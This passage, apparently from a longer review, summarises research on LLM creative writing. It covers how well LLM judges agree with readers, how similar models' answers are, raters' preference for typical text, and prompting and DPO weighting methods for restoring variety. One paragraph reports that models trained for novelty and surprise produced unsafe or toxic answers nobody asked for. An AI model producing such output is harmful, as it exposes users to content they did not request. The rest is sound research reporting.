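A developer who keeps the three highest-scoring stories gets the same plot three times. Each score may be fair, since A, B and C could all be well written, but a model trained on them learns that lighthouse stories are about rescues. A similarity filter like Deita's helps only if the three stories are close enough in wording and content for the filter to catch.

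To estimate creativity, researchers often measure diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Diversity isn't the same as creativity, because a model that writes random words gives very diverse answers that aren't creative.

### Do judges agree with readers?

The best judges agree with ordinary readers fairly often. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with readers on 73% of pairs. Reward models trained on about 44,000 similar pairs reached 78%.

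*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports much lower average accuracy, 53.9% for 14 LLM judges and 58.2% for reward models, where guessing would give 50%. But in English, the best judge reached 68.7% and the best reward model 81.8%, close to the *LitBench* results. The judges' accuracy also varied widely between genres, so a developer can't assume that a judge will work as well for one kind of writing as for another.

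Experts and Reddit readers may value different qualities in writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that different groups of readers reward different features of a text. One group, mostly lay readers, valued rich but accessible language. This could help explain why lay readers often prefer AI-written texts while experts tend to prefer human ones.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared a judge's scores with experts' choices between passages. Experts were more likely to prefer the passage the judge scored as more novel (odds ratio 1.88). The judge also scored whether unusual expressions made sense in context. Those scores matched crowd workers' choices but didn't predict the experts' choices. The judge was therefore better at finding unusual phrases than at telling whether they made sense in context.

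In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that LLM judges' rankings of models typically correlated with human panels' rankings at 0.35 or lower. Using a different judge often changed the order of the models.

Some judges may reward polish instead of originality. *LLM Review* (2026) found that larger models got higher creativity scores from a judge but scored about the same as smaller ones on rule-based measures of novelty.

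People also disagree about creativity. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked 30 Korean essays and agreed less on the two creativity criteria than on the total score. To get a more reliable average, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and judges matched these averages less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Part of this drop is probably statistical, since correlations tend to fall when there is less variation to explain. But the drop still matters to a developer who keeps only the very top of a pool.

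### How similar are models' answers?

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

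A similarity of 0.8 between answers to the same request is hard to interpret without a comparison, because such answers share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using answers from 43 of the original study's models. It examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety.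 The models seem to repeat ideas, but the original comparison makes the repetition look more extreme than it is.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them included a river, compared with 90.2% in the answers from the original study. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

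Nobody knows how often people would choose a river for the same request. The metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters may contribute to this sameness by preferring text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, express the idea as a formula for how people rate an answer:

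rating = true value + α × log(probability of the answer) + prompt term

The probability comes from a pretrained model and stands for how typical the text is. The prompt term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If α is above 0, people rate the more typical of two equally good answers higher.

The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating when the difference between its typicality and its rival's was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

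Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A pretrained model also tends to give clear, fluent text a higher probability, and people have good reason to prefer such text. The estimate of α may therefore partly reflect real differences in quality. The test used ratings of helpfulness, not creativity.

Even a small α can have a large effect after reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, *Verbalized Sampling* shows that the best possible result for the training objective is:

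new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true value / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3, and after training the model tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

Selecting fine-tuning data by such ratings could have a similar effect, because more of the top-rated answers would be typical ones. But ratings are unlikely to be the only cause, because *Verbalized Sampling* cites evidence that fine-tuning can itself reduce variety. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares fiction written by one family of models after pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and reports that training after pretraining reduces variation in theme, emotion and style.

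### Getting variety back with a prompt

Much of the variety seems to survive training. *Verbalized Sampling* recovers some of it by asking the model for five answers and a probability for each. The table compares this with asking for one answer and with asking for a plain list of five. The measured score is based on embeddings and runs from 0 to 100. People rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how different the two answers in a pair were.

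| Request | Poems: measured | Poems: people | Stories: measured | Stories: people | Jokes: measured | Jokes: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 1.90 | 22.2 | 2.74 | 30.0 | 1.83 |
| List of five | 18.3 | 2.07 | 29.6 | 2.76 | 58.8 | 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 2.39 | 34.7 | 3.06 | 62.5 | 3.01 |

On the measured score, a plain list gave between 59% and 89% of the improvement. People also saw most of the improvement with a plain list for jokes, but hardly any for stories. Asking for probabilities slightly lowered the quality scores given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all three kinds of writing, with the largest drop for stories, from 59.3 to 56.5.

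Later evidence gives less support for using the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method performed about the same as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

Rewording the request can also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would use, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers were impossible to classify.

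Variety in training data also seems to help outside creative writing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 maths problems in each of several ways, and another model solved them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.2% on three maths tests before this training. Its score fell to 26.1% after training on problems written one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with problems written in lists and to 32.7% when GPT-4.1 gave a probability with each problem.

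### Giving unusual answers more weight

Developers can also change the training itself. In Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, DPO gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is unusual:

loss for a pair = deviation of the preferred answer × ordinary DPO loss

Deviation is an answer's average distance from the other answers to the same prompt. In the lighthouse example, suppose the distance between two stories is 0 if they share a plot and 1 otherwise. Stories A, B and C each differ from three of the other five, so their deviation is 0.6. D, E and F each differ from all five, so their deviation is 1. Chung and colleagues rescale these values so that the lowest is 0 and the total equals the number of answers, so A, B and C get a weight of 0 and D, E and F get a weight of 2.

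If the higher-scored answer is preferred in each pair, the model learns twice as much as usual from pairs that prefer D or E to F. F is just as unusual, but the weighting never favors it because it is never the preferred answer. So the ratings supply the value part of creativity and the weights the novelty part. With real embeddings, the distances between the rescue stories would vary, so not all three would get a weight of 0.

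Chung and colleagues trained two models on more than 400,000 stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, using upvotes to decide which story in a pair was better. Five of the researchers then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries of the stories, so they couldn't judge prose style. The table shows how often they chose the Llama 3.1 8B model trained with deviation weights and how often they chose the other model.

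| Rival | Best story: weighted model | Best story: rival | More diverse: weighted model | More diverse: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Same model with ordinary DPO | 50% | 34% | 62% | 26% |

The comparison with ordinary DPO tests the weights better than the comparison with GPT-4o, because models trained on these Reddit stories were more diverse than GPT-4o even without the weights. The weighted model was significantly more diverse than the ordinary DPO model, but the difference in quality could be due to chance. The judges barely agreed about diversity in this comparison, with an agreement score of 0.12, where 0 means no better than chance.

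How much quality drops depends on the data. Some weighted models scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO models on a reward model trained to predict upvotes. Scores fell more clearly when there were at most four stories per prompt, probably because more of the preferred stories had a weight of 0. A minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this drop but reduced the extra variety.

Some of the variety may also come from the weighted model ignoring the prompt. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone who doubts they are fit for a new position of power. The weighted model's four stories were about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm and a child who meets spirits while diving. The summaries of the last two don't include a king, even a metaphorical one, although the full stories might.

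### Rewarding surprise as well

Ismayilzada and colleagues extended this method to several parts of creativity at once. Their weight for each pair is:

weight = *a* × diversity + *b* × novelty + *c* × surprise + *d* × quality

All four scores describe the preferred answer, and the developer chooses *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Diversity is how much the answer differs from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty measures whether the answer's words are more or less closely related to each other than is usual for that prompt. Surprise is the answer's perplexity under another language model, and quality is its score from a reward model.

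One study trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 42,058 pairs of human answers to creativity tests, such as thinking of new uses for an object. Models trained for one trait, such as novelty, scored highest on that trait. Adding a reward model's score improved measured quality but lowered scores on the targeted trait.

These automatic results have the same weakness as Deita's MT-Bench scores, since the evaluation measured diversity, novelty and surprise with the same formulas that guided the training. Perplexity is particularly easy to raise, because nonsense also scores as surprising.

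Human judgments provide more independent evidence, but there are few of them. People made 320 blind comparisons on one task, sentence completion, using only four prompts. That is about 16 comparisons for each of the 20 pairings of a trained model with a rival. The model trained for diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four rivals, including GPT-4o and a model trained with ordinary DPO. The version also trained on the reward model's score did slightly worse, which suggests that this score was a poor guide to what people found creative.

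Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models produced more unsafe or toxic answers, even when nobody had asked for them. The training data included tests of malevolent creativity, so the new objective may not be the only cause.

### Does selection for variety work?

Data can be selected for variety without changing the training objective. *Diverse, not Short* selects 3,000 preference pairs for diversity and quality while keeping answer lengths equal. Training on these pairs made Llama 3.1 8B and several Olmo 2 models more diverse on four creative tasks, with small losses or gains in quality. DivPO, an earlier method, trains models to prefer good, unusual answers to poor, typical ones. In Chung and colleagues' tests, it increased diversity less than deviation weights did, but its quality scores were often slightly higher.

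All these methods compare an answer with others to the same prompt. A simpler method is to rank a pool by a judge's creativity score, but none of the studies tests this against random selection. Their findings about judges and familiar text suggest that this method would produce polished stories more reliably than original ones.

A model with a high diversity score may still tell stories with similar structures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that both became less varied even when the training was designed to preserve diversity. The paper notes that earlier methods had mostly measured success by differences in wording or embeddings. Two stories with different characters and settings can be far apart on those measures even if both open with the weather and end with a reconciliation.

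*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) further trains a pretrained model on more varied fiction before reinforcement learning. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already write, so a model that can write more kinds of story has a wider range to draw on when training rewards the good ones.
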